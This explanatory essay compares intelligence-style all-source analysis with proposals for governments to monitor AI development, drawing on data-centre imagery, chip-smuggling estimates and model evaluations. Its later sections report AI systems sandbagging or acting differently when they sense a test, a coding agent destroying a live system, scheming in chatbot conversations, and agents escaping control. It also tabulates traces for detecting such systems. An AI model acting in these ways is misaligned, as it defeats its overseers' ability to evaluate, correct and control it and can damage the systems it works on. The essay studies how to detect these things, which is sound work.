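# All-source intelligence analysis as a model for government monitoring of AI

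## All-source analysis and the 2021 proposal to monitor AI

All-source analysis is the intelligence practice of combining reports from every available kind of source, secret and public, into one assessment for decision-makers. Governments have used it for decades to assess foreign armies, weapons programmes and terrorist groups. AI poses a similar problem. A fairly small number of companies, some of them foreign, build systems that matter to national security and the economy. Some of the facts a government would want about those systems are scattered across public documents, and others are hidden inside the firms.

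In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continuously measure and monitor AI, much as they already track inflation. Their proposal has much in common with all-source analysis but differs from it most in what a government may look at.

### The collection disciplines

Intelligence agencies divide their work by collection discipline, which is a way of gathering intelligence that uses one kind of source. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* defines them more fully:

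- Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, and mostly from people who talk openly to attachés and debriefers, not from spies.
- Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals.
- Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) comes from satellite and aerial imagery and from mapping.
- Imagery intelligence (IMINT) is the pictures alone; the American list counts it separately, although geospatial intelligence already takes it in.
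- Measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT) identifies objects and events from physical traits that instruments can measure.
- Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from publicly available material such as newspapers, journals, commercial databases and the internet.

In the United States, some agencies developed around single intelligence disciplines. The National Security Agency intercepts signals, for instance, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handles imagery. Each can issue reports from its own material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence distinguishes these from "all-source" reports, which draw on every available type of collection.

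Single-source reports and all-source assessments also answer different questions. Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which an engineer at an AI firm tells a friend that the firm's new model has caught up with the best American one. A single-source report passes on what the engineer said, and it is accurate if the engineer said it. An all-source analyst has to judge whether the firm has in fact caught up. The intercept is then one piece of evidence among several, since the engineer may be boasting or may have one narrow test in mind. Thomas Fingar, in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describes the analyst's job as evaluating, integrating and interpreting information, and thinks that insight into why something is happening often helps officials more than another fact does. In Britain, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) sets common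 standards for government analysts, including that an assessment should rest on all the relevant sources available.

### One question through the intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies describe their routine as a cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. For example, a minister deciding whether to tighten controls on chip exports might start the cycle by asking how far a particular foreign developer is behind the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at the time.

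Planning turns this into a requirement, something that collectors can look for. This is hard because "behind" is ambiguous. The developer's released models could be a year behind while an unreleased one is level, or the firm could lag in general but lead in writing software. Fingar warns analysts against simply relaying a customer's question to the collectors. They should first ask what the question is meant to clarify, and what information would clarify it most. This minister cares about chips, so the useful version is probably something like "How many months separate the developer's best model, released or not, from the best anywhere, and how much of that delay comes from a shortage of compute (the computing power used to train and run models)?"

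Collection comes next. Open-source staff gather the developer's papers, prices and published test scores. Imagery might show a new data centre, a human source might describe an unreleased model, and an intercept might mention a chip order. The agencies call all this "raw intelligence" because nobody has examined it thoroughly yet. Processing then puts it into a form analysts can use. Linguists translate the technical reports, imagery specialists label the pictures, and someone tries to make test scores from different developers comparable.

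In the analysis step, the analyst compares the reports. Suppose the published scores indicate that the developer is nine months behind, while the human source describes an internal model that matches the frontier. Both reports can be true if the internal model is new, but one is wrong if the source is describing the model that outsiders have already tested. The analyst has to work out which is the case, look for other evidence, such as whether the developer owns enough chips to have trained such a model, and commit to a judgement, stating how uncertain it is.

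Dissemination means getting that judgement to the minister before the decision. Fingar says that getting the answer completely right often matters less than getting something useful to the right person in time. Evaluation, or feedback, is the last step, and it produces new requirements for the next cycle. For example, the minister may ask whether the gap is narrowing, and the analyst may have noticed that nobody knows how many chips the developer has. The cycle has to move quickly for AI because a single model release on either side can make last month's answer wrong.

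### The American move to integrated analysis

An agency can run the whole intelligence cycle on one kind of source, and the American system worked roughly that way during the Cold War. The 9/11 Commission recalled in *How to Do It?* (2004), its report's chapter on reorganising the government, that agencies could count Soviet tanks and missiles without much integration. Each gathered its own information and shared it with the others through finished reports. That arrangement did not suit terrorist plots. The first structural problem the commission listed was that agencies still organised intelligence around their collection disciplines rather than a joint mission, so no part of the system held all the relevant information.

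The commission recommended a National Counterterrorism Center to pool foreign and domestic intelligence on terrorism, and a national director to oversee the intelligence agencies. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform After Five Years* ranks the act as the most significant intelligence law since 1947.

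The commission had wanted further centres for other subjects, but the new director's office decided in 2005 not to build them. Fingar, who ran analysis there, gives two reasons. Analysts who move away from the officials they serve lose insight into what those officials need and some of the officials' trust. The counterterrorism centre had also added to duplication, since no agency abolished or much reduced its own counterterrorism unit when the centre opened. The office instead made an inventory of who knew what across the agencies and tried to let analysts work together remotely. Fingar made many of these decisions and admits that the favourable verdict on them is largely subjective. Anyone who wants a government to follow AI faces the same choice between a central body and a network of specialists who work close to the officials they serve.

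### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

When they wrote the paper, Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, so Clark had a commercial stake in how governments would monitor AI.

Whittlestone and Clark start from governments' lack of information about AI. Governments had been slow to notice the spread of face recognition through private firms such as Clearview AI, the arrival of deepfakes, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that helped to radicalise people. Officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too slow and ad hoc. They accept that an expert group is sometimes the best option, but argue that a government without continuous monitoring often won't know when to convene one.

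Whittlestone and Clark also argue that the gap is unnecessary. AI researchers publish most of what a monitor would need, including scores on shared tests (benchmarks) and many preprints. The technologies that surprised governments had been in development for over a decade. Some progress is also predictable in broad terms. Research on "scaling laws" had found regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance, which they compare to Moore's Law as a rough guide for planners.

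The proposal defines measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. It defines monitoring as "operationalizing measurement over time", which means repeating the same measurement to detect changes. A government that monitors several things can compare their trends. For example, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, it could put money into defence.

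Whittlestone and Clark want governments to monitor both AI systems already in use and new capabilities. Officials could test existing systems for bias, robustness and potential for misuse. To follow new capabilities, they could count publications by field, follow benchmark scores, read individual papers closely, and track inputs such as compute, data and funding, which may give earlier warning than performance does. Publication counts show where researchers' attention is going. Whittlestone and Clark cite the AI Index, an annual Stanford survey that Clark helped to write, which found that computer vision made up 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020. Officials could also combine measures. A field with many papers but little movement on its benchmarks is probably stuck and may need a different kind of funding. Comparing scores on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with scores on its harder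 variants shows whether systems are becoming more reliable or only better at the original test.

Some areas of AI had no good measure of progress. Whittlestone and Clark's main example is robotics, where experiments are expensive and no two laboratories have the same physical conditions. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. Whittlestone and Clark understand that the company ended it because progress was disappointing. A government could fund such tests for longer than a company would.

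The 2021 proposal describes six uses for the monitoring results. Officials could check whether products comply with regulation, and go on checking as firms update them. They could publish rankings, so that buyers favour fairer or more energy-efficient systems. They could set firmer standards for impact assessments, which industry might otherwise write for itself. They could also compare their country's strengths with those of others, direct research money, and get early warning of risks and opportunities. The minister's question about the foreign developer falls somewhere between the country comparisons and the early warning.

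For a start they suggest small pilot projects, each tied to a need that some part of government already has:

- finding out whom existing AI datasets leave out, and paying to fill the gaps
- using publication data to see where a country leads or lags
- holding competitions, for instance to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems
- funding better assessment methods in commercially important fields
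- tracking which economic tasks AI systems are taking on
- keeping a national record of harms
- counting AI adoption sector by sector
- monitoring who controls the talent, compute and data that AI progress depends on

The 2021 proposal is fairly firm on the division of work. Government should set the objectives and keep control of the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes), but it can subcontract much of the rest to universities and companies. In-house work should produce results that fit policy, train officials who understand the technology, and reduce dependence on outsiders. The proposal leaves the institutional form open, with options including extra money for existing teams, a new department, or a network across government and academia with a central team that coordinates and synthesises. The network is quite close to what Fingar's office chose for the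 intelligence agencies. The proposal's main concern is that a measurement body could be disconnected from decision-makers and so answer questions they haven't asked, a failure that intelligence managers would also recognise.

### From an audit to monitoring: face recognition

The proposal's fullest example is bias in face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit which found that commercial vision systems from firms including IBM and Microsoft performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its product. The audit was measurement in the strict sense because it reduced uncertainty about a few products at one point in time.

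The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, published a far larger test of more than a hundred face-recognition systems. NIST found significant demographic disparities and released about 1,200 further pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades had built on a dataset and method that NIST developed earlier, and Whittlestone and Clark take this as a sign that public spending on measurement helps other researchers.

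Whittlestone and Clark class both the small audit and the large one as periodic audits rather than monitoring, since NIST had said only that it might do further studies. Monitoring would begin when a government routinely ran such tests on whatever was on sale, producing a continuous stream of results. The tests would need repeating because firms retrain and adjust their systems all the time, so a product that passed in January may be a different product by June. With continuous results, an official could see whether IBM's fix had lasted and whether newcomers were repeating the old errors, and firms would know that their systems were being checked.

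### How close this comes to all-source analysis

Whittlestone and Clark compare their scheme with inflation figures, road-traffic counts, COVID-19 data and the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, but never with intelligence work. Clark's *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023) uses the image of "technical observatories", which implies watching what is in plain view, and recommends that policymakers build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications. Describing the 2021 proposal as a kind of all-source analysis is therefore an interpretation, not Whittlestone and Clark's own account.

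This reading has some support, since both practices combine many streams of information for officials who lack the time or expertise to do it themselves, and both depend on a requirement from those officials. But an intelligence service mostly studies people who don't want to be studied, and it has methods for getting information about them anyway. Whittlestone and Clark rely mainly on what companies and researchers make publicly available. In a footnote, they say that governments would analyse commercially available systems and would not seek corporate information beyond what a standard customer could expect to get. They explicitly reject "privileged access" to firms' intellectual property as a means of measurement.

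In a passage on national security, they loosen this restriction and accept that some monitoring will "naturally rely on private (classified) data", or on industry and government sharing confidential information about emerging threats. The two positions are compatible if firms share voluntarily and the classified material concerns foreign threats. But the restriction in the footnote still limits early warning, because ordinary customers can't see a model until its release, and models still in training matter more for this purpose. Whittlestone and Clark themselves suggest watching where developers use large amounts of compute, because highly capable systems are likely to appear there. Since customers can't see this either, Whittlestone and Clark estimated compute from published papers, which works only as long as developers publish the details.

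The two approaches also differ in purpose. Fingar describes intelligence as a support function that informs people who then act. Whittlestone and Clark want monitoring to inform officials and also to influence the industry directly, through rankings and competitions. Firms that know the ranking criteria have a reason to design systems to score well on them, which makes the same measures less trustworthy as evidence. Whittlestone and Clark also combine measures in several places but give no general method for handling conflicting sources, which all-source analysts would consider central to their job.

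### The 2023 version and the three predictions

In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adopted the definitions of measurement and monitoring but dropped the restriction to a customer's view. It proposed that government require standardised reporting from developers, with a legal duty to disclose information about systems above some threshold of risk. It also wanted the British government to ask developers for notice before they began large training runs. These proposals come closer to intelligence practice, and the institute uses the word once, in recommending "investing in intelligence" on other countries' AI capabilities. It hopes governments that know how far along their rivals are will feel less pressure to race.

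The institute's study also provides an early check on Whittlestone and Clark, who ended with three predictions of what would happen if governments did not act. They expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring and deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address. They expected the information gap between governments and industry to widen, so that deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, ill-informed laws. And they expected others to do the monitoring instead, most likely privately funded bodies that would measure what suited commercial interests. All three predictions depend on governments not acting, which limits how well anyone can test them. In July 2023 the institute found that Britain still lacked the infrastructure to track AI, but Britain and the United States each set up a testing institute soon afterwards, and from then on it was no longer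 clear that governments were failing to act.

The evidence is strongest for the widening gap. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Two years earlier, Whittlestone and Clark had assumed that an official could learn much of this from the paper describing a model. The GPT-4 example doesn't show whether the gap then led to hurried laws.

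Harmful deployments are harder to judge because the obvious source, the AI Incident Database, depends on news stories and user reports. The database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems failed or did damage. The institute expects it to lean towards spectacular failures and miss small, pervasive ones. The number of recorded incidents could also rise because of more news coverage, not only because of more harm.

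Outsiders filled the gap, but mostly not the ones Whittlestone and Clark feared. The institute surveyed the main monitoring projects and found that venture capitalists were behind one of them, the annual State of AI Report, which it thought might lean towards industry's concerns. The others included Stanford's AI Index, a database of large models from the non-profit research group Epoch, the non-profit incident database and the European Commission's AI Watch. The weaknesses the institute found in these had more to do with limited resources and access than with commercial bias. They included small organisations that might not last, volunteer labour and dependence on what developers chose to disclose. Epoch had to fill in missing compute figures with best guesses and could not see unreleased models. At least two of the projects, the AI Index and the incident database, were not a response to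 governments' failure to take up the proposal, because they already existed in 2021 and Whittlestone and Clark cite both.

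## What each kind of source can show about AI

Answering the minister's question about the foreign developer requires more than the published material that Whittlestone and Clark mainly relied on. An analyst has to know what the developer's models can do, including the unreleased ones, and what hardware it can use, and each kind of source covers only part of this.

### Public material

Papers explain how a developer built a model, benchmark scores measure its performance on known tests, and public code gives an idea of what engineers are working on. Procurement records list what public bodies buy and from whom. An analyst can use these sources to infer roughly how good a developer's released models are, which methods it uses, and where a government is putting AI to work. However, developers choose what to publish, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and they can pick flattering benchmarks.

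AI companies occasionally publish something by accident. In March 2026, outsiders learned of Claude Mythos Preview, an unannounced Anthropic model, from an unsecured data cache that also revealed the company's internal risk assessment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of what basic open-source methods can find, though analysts can't count on such mistakes.

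DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and said that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Yet public evidence of the company's capabilities was already available. Chinese media had been profiling DeepSeek since 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities more than once. Institutional Investor found a Bloomberg column from mid-2024 on the strong reception of DeepSeek Coder V2, an openly released model.

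Some of this looks convincing only in hindsight. The Cipher Brief mentions a glowing profile and a large new office among the signs, but a start-up that later failed could easily have had both. The released models were much better evidence because anyone could download and test them. It's also unclear what the intelligence agencies knew, since their work is classified and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the chatbot by autumn 2024.

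*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) attributes the DeepSeek shock to an assumption in Washington that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. An anecdote in The Washington Times (2025) fits this explanation. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told American officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, so the estimate was good, but OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

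Public material was much less informative about DeepSeek's resources. The company disclosed only the cost of the final, successful training run. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* collects far higher outside guesses, including one of around 50,000 Nvidia chips and another of more than $1 billion for the earlier stages of development. These came from unnamed people, and nobody outside the company could check them.

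### Imagery of data centres and their power supply

Developers can keep quiet about their chips, but it is harder to hide the heat that the chips produce. The research group Epoch AI uses this to estimate computing power from satellite pictures, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes. Its staff look for large buildings with three features: cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans, measure them, and calculate in two steps:

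- Power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat
- Number of chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ power needed per chip, including the rest of the server and the network

Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment works fairly well. At a Google building in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two fans each came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was implausible for its size.

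The second step needs information that the picture doesn't contain. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the visible evidence is finished buildings, blurred colours on turning fans, water vapour above some towers, and parked cars. From these the analysts conclude that three buildings were running by August 2026. They estimate 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The H100 figure also depends on which Huawei chips are inside and on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the server racks. Satellite images can't show whether those chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

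Imagery is especially useful for checking what companies say. In April 2025 the Emirati firm Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a picture taken 18 days earlier that shows unfinished foundations. The steel was nearing completion only around August. The same report describes xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 there by April 2025, and xAI began to remove the extra ones after public complaints.

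Construction is easier to follow from the outside than operation, because a finished building looks much the same over time. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans, and small sites are easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The tenant is often secret even at a well-studied site, since AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

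### Network signals

Records of network traffic show which accounts and machines are in contact, when, and how heavily. Companies that run AI models see much of this traffic on their own servers, so they don't have to intercept it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It said the laboratories were using the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

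According to TechInformed, Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. If the logs are as Anthropic describes them, this is strong evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic competes with these laboratories and outsiders can't inspect its logs. The traffic also can't show how much the laboratories' models improved as a result, which is what the minister would want to know.

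Bollinger and colleagues think such records could be used more widely, to detect AI agents. The most capable models run mostly in the data centres of a few cloud providers, so an agent that relies on one has to contact those providers at every step of its reasoning. They call this contact the most reliable structural detection point now available. It helps much less with a model run on someone's own hardware, because the reasoning produces no traffic to a provider. A government also sees the providers' records only if they share them or the law requires them to.

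### Finance and trade records

Epoch AI uses company accounts, such as chip makers' sales reports, to estimate how many AI chips of each type firms have sold, and customs and production data to estimate which countries the chips went to. These estimates give a rough ceiling on what a developer could train. But Epoch AI points out that its data on chip owners don't show who uses the chips, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on.

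China is harder to cover. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion for lack of information. The Federal Reserve's staff calculated these figures from Epoch AI's data, so the official figures are not a second, independent source.

Smuggled chips don't appear in trade records under their real description. The United States has banned the export of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and two American research groups have tried to estimate how many get through anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published the first estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The paper combines reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets with a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers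 found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock figures that sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

CNAS modeled two routes for smuggling chips into China. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers and order in bulk. The simulation drew random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of front companies, and produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling would hardly matter at the low end, but near the top it could have supplied up to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

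Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from diversion and from resale. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For diversion, the researchers added up cases from indictments and press investigations and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of this, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that around a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their final estimate was 530,000,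 with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. For resale, they multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles and got 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be about a third of China's total computing power. The two sides agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because some cases appear on both lists and the resale calculation uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging the two sets of simulations narrows the range, so part of the apparent precision comes from the method. Its comparison includes the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million), but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure too.

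Still, the estimates are more informative than the industry's own account. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. CyberScoop contrasts his statement with the charges American prosecutors brought in the spring of 2026, when they accused six men within three weeks of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The minister could reasonably conclude that smuggling is large enough to matter. But the estimates don't show whether the developer in question has any of the smuggled chips, and they exclude chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, which is generally legal.

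### People

Human sources can describe things that outsiders can barely see, such as a model still in training, a planned purchase of chips or a dispute about safety. A source recruited inside a foreign laboratory might be the only way to learn that an unreleased model has reached the frontier. But the source may be boasting, or may be judging the model by a single test. A defector's inside knowledge also stops on the day they leave, and in AI it is out of date within months.

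Analysts can sometimes check what people say against other records. After remarks by DeepSeek's founder leaked, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tested each of the main technical claims against company disclosures, technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. For example, it examined whether the Chinese company Meituan could plausibly have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 domestic chips.

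Whistleblowers come forward on their own, but governments can encourage them. The think tank CNAS wants the United States to pay people who report illegal chip exports, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for securities fraud. CNAS estimates that the commission's programme has helped collect $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

Much useful information can be gathered openly, because engineers at domestic companies could explain what they see. The Cipher Brief complains that American intelligence staff face heavy bureaucracy before they may contact people in US industry, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection.

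### Reports that developers must file by law

A legal duty to report can give a government information that a developer would prefer to keep private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

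An analyst can learn from a framework which dangers a company tests for and what it has promised to do about them. A series of incident reports may reveal that several companies are having the same problem. But developers write these reports themselves and can't report incidents they fail to notice. The reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, so they are of limited use as early warning. The two laws are of little help with the minister's foreign developer, which may do no business in either state.

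A proposal from June 2024 would have required reports at an earlier stage, when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. It adapted coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice in which the finder of a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Developers and independent researchers would tell a coordinating office in the American government about "dual-use" capabilities, which could cause serious harm but may also help with defence. The office would pass the important reports to the agencies responsible for each risk. For example, if a developer found that its unreleased model could break into industrial control systems, the government could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in power stations before its release. The proposal built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

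### Direct model evaluation

In a model evaluation, the tester gives an AI model a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and records how often it succeeds. The classic intelligence disciplines have no close counterpart, since they mostly collect traces that something leaves behind or what people say about it. Testing a captured aircraft is perhaps the nearest comparison, but a model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse as a result. Interviewing a human source is also similar, because the source can respond to questions, but an evaluator can put the same question to a thousand identical copies of a model with small changes in the wording, which an interviewer can't do with a person.

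Bollinger and colleagues use a formula from Voudouris and colleagues that makes the logic clearer:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, *θ* stands for the model's hidden properties, and *π* for the test conditions, including the task's difficulty and any hints that someone is watching. The evaluator keeps the model fixed, varies the conditions, and observes how the probability of the behaviour changes. Voudouris and colleagues compare an AI system's capabilities to the fragility of a glass, which shows only when something hits it.

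An AI model's success on a test proves that it has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because different instructions, better software tools or further training might have brought the ability out.

A test's result depends partly on how much compute the test allows. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows five attempts will see no success about 95% of the time. An attacker who can pay for 500 attempts has an over 99% chance of at least one success. Results also depend on how long the model may reason before it answers. A report that a model "cannot" do something should therefore include how much compute the evaluators used.

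The reasoning that some models write before answering also includes suspicions that they are being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously when a task looks like a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use. This is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of ability that it passes, because a model can't fake a correct solution to a hard problem, though it could do badly on purpose.

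All of this assumes that the evaluator has the model. A government can test what a foreign developer has released, and in DeepSeek's case such tests would have been the best evidence available in mid-2024. It can't normally test the unreleased model that the minister is worried about.

### Traces of AI outside human control

Evaluations also take place mostly before release, and systems can later cause problems that nobody tested for. Bollinger and colleagues cite an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They examine whether outsiders could detect AI systems acting outside human control, using open sources and the methods that security firms use to track hackers. They consider both an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources, and an authorised system that gradually exceeds its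 role inside an institution, but not people who misuse AI.

The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation. They identified 12 observable traces and rated each on feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect it with current open-source methods) and on how useful a sighting would be as evidence.

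| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users in which an AI system manipulates or disobeys | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
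| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that suggest institutional drift | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information about vendors' security and supply chains | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical patterns in the infrastructure that agents use | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
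| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The first trace has the most evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with chatbots and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over that period. Users choose which conversations to post, and odd ones attract attention, so these reports are better evidence that such behaviour occurs than of how common it is.

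The other ratings depend largely on expert judgement. The high rating for unusually thorough work, for instance, comes from a chapter based on three of the interviews. The experts reasoned that human attackers usually do no more than they need to, while an autonomous system has less reason to stop.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources complement closed ones but cannot replace them. Open sources can reveal anomalies, and people outside governments and AI companies can use them. But they can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records, such as a developer's internal logs, are private. In the clearest example, the fifth row of the table, feasibility rises from low to high once a regulator can see the data.

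Nobody has yet validated these methods on confirmed cases, and the study's researchers knew of none when it appeared in June 2026. In the next three months, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Those incidents would be an obvious way to test which of the 12 traces an outsider could have seen.

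## How separate reports become one judgement

No single source can settle whether the minister's foreign developer has an unreleased model at the frontier, so an analyst has to combine several. American agencies follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. British analysts follow similar standards from PHIA. Both sets of standards came after a serious intelligence failure over Iraq.

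### Rating and tracing the sources

The analyst starts by asking how good each source is. ODNI's list of relevant factors includes the information's accuracy and age, possible deception, and the source's access, motives, bias and expertise. Access means being in a position to know. An engineer who trains the developer's models is well placed to know what the newest one can do, while a salesperson at the same firm may be just as honest but knows only what colleagues say.

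The WMD Commission, the official American inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, explained in 2005 that checking a human source takes two groups of people. Analysts can judge whether the source's story is consistent, technically plausible and credible given the access the source claims. The officers who collect the information have to confirm that the source has this access, test the source's motives, and make sure no hostile service controls the source. Someone who had only read the right technical papers could invent an account of an AI training run that passed all the analysts' checks.

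Next, the analyst traces each report to its origin. Suppose the engineer talks to an intelligence officer and then to a journalist. The officer's report and the newspaper story share one source, so if the engineer is wrong, both are wrong. This is circular reporting, in which the same information arrives by more than one route and so seems to be confirmed. It happens easily with public material on AI, since dozens of articles can repeat one leaked remark. The estimates of chip smuggling into China have a milder version of the problem because several of them draw on CNAS.

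The analyst also lists rival explanations. A busy new data centre might be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or serve a tenant. ODNI asks for alternatives especially when a judgement is very uncertain or an unlikely event would have a large impact. Analysts must separate information from assumptions and explain what would change if an assumption were wrong. PHIA adds that they should include contradictory information where it significantly affects the judgement.

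### Weighing the evidence: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst wants to know whether a foreign laboratory has trained a model above some threshold of capability, and starts with a probability of 20%. It is easier to work with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Here they are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

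$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{model exists})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no such model})}$$

The fraction shows how much likelier the evidence is if the laboratory has the model than if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Times likelier if the model exists | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Imagery of a data centre | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
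| Report from a human source | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Press story, if independent | 4 | 12 | 92% |
| Press story, if from the same person | 1 | 3 | 75% |

The last two rows are alternatives. If the journalist found someone else who knows, the story counts as much as another human report. If the journalist spoke to the same person, the story adds nothing, because that person would have told the journalist the same thing whether or not it was true. An analyst who can't find out which happened should end up somewhere between 75% and 92%.

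The imagery and the human report could overlap too. If the source saw the new building and inferred from that alone that the model exists, the analyst has counted the building twice. The result also depends on guesses. With a starting probability of 10% instead of 20%, the same imagery and human report give 57% instead of 75%. If the starting probability stays at 20% but the human report is only twice as likely when the model exists as when it doesn't, the result is 60%.

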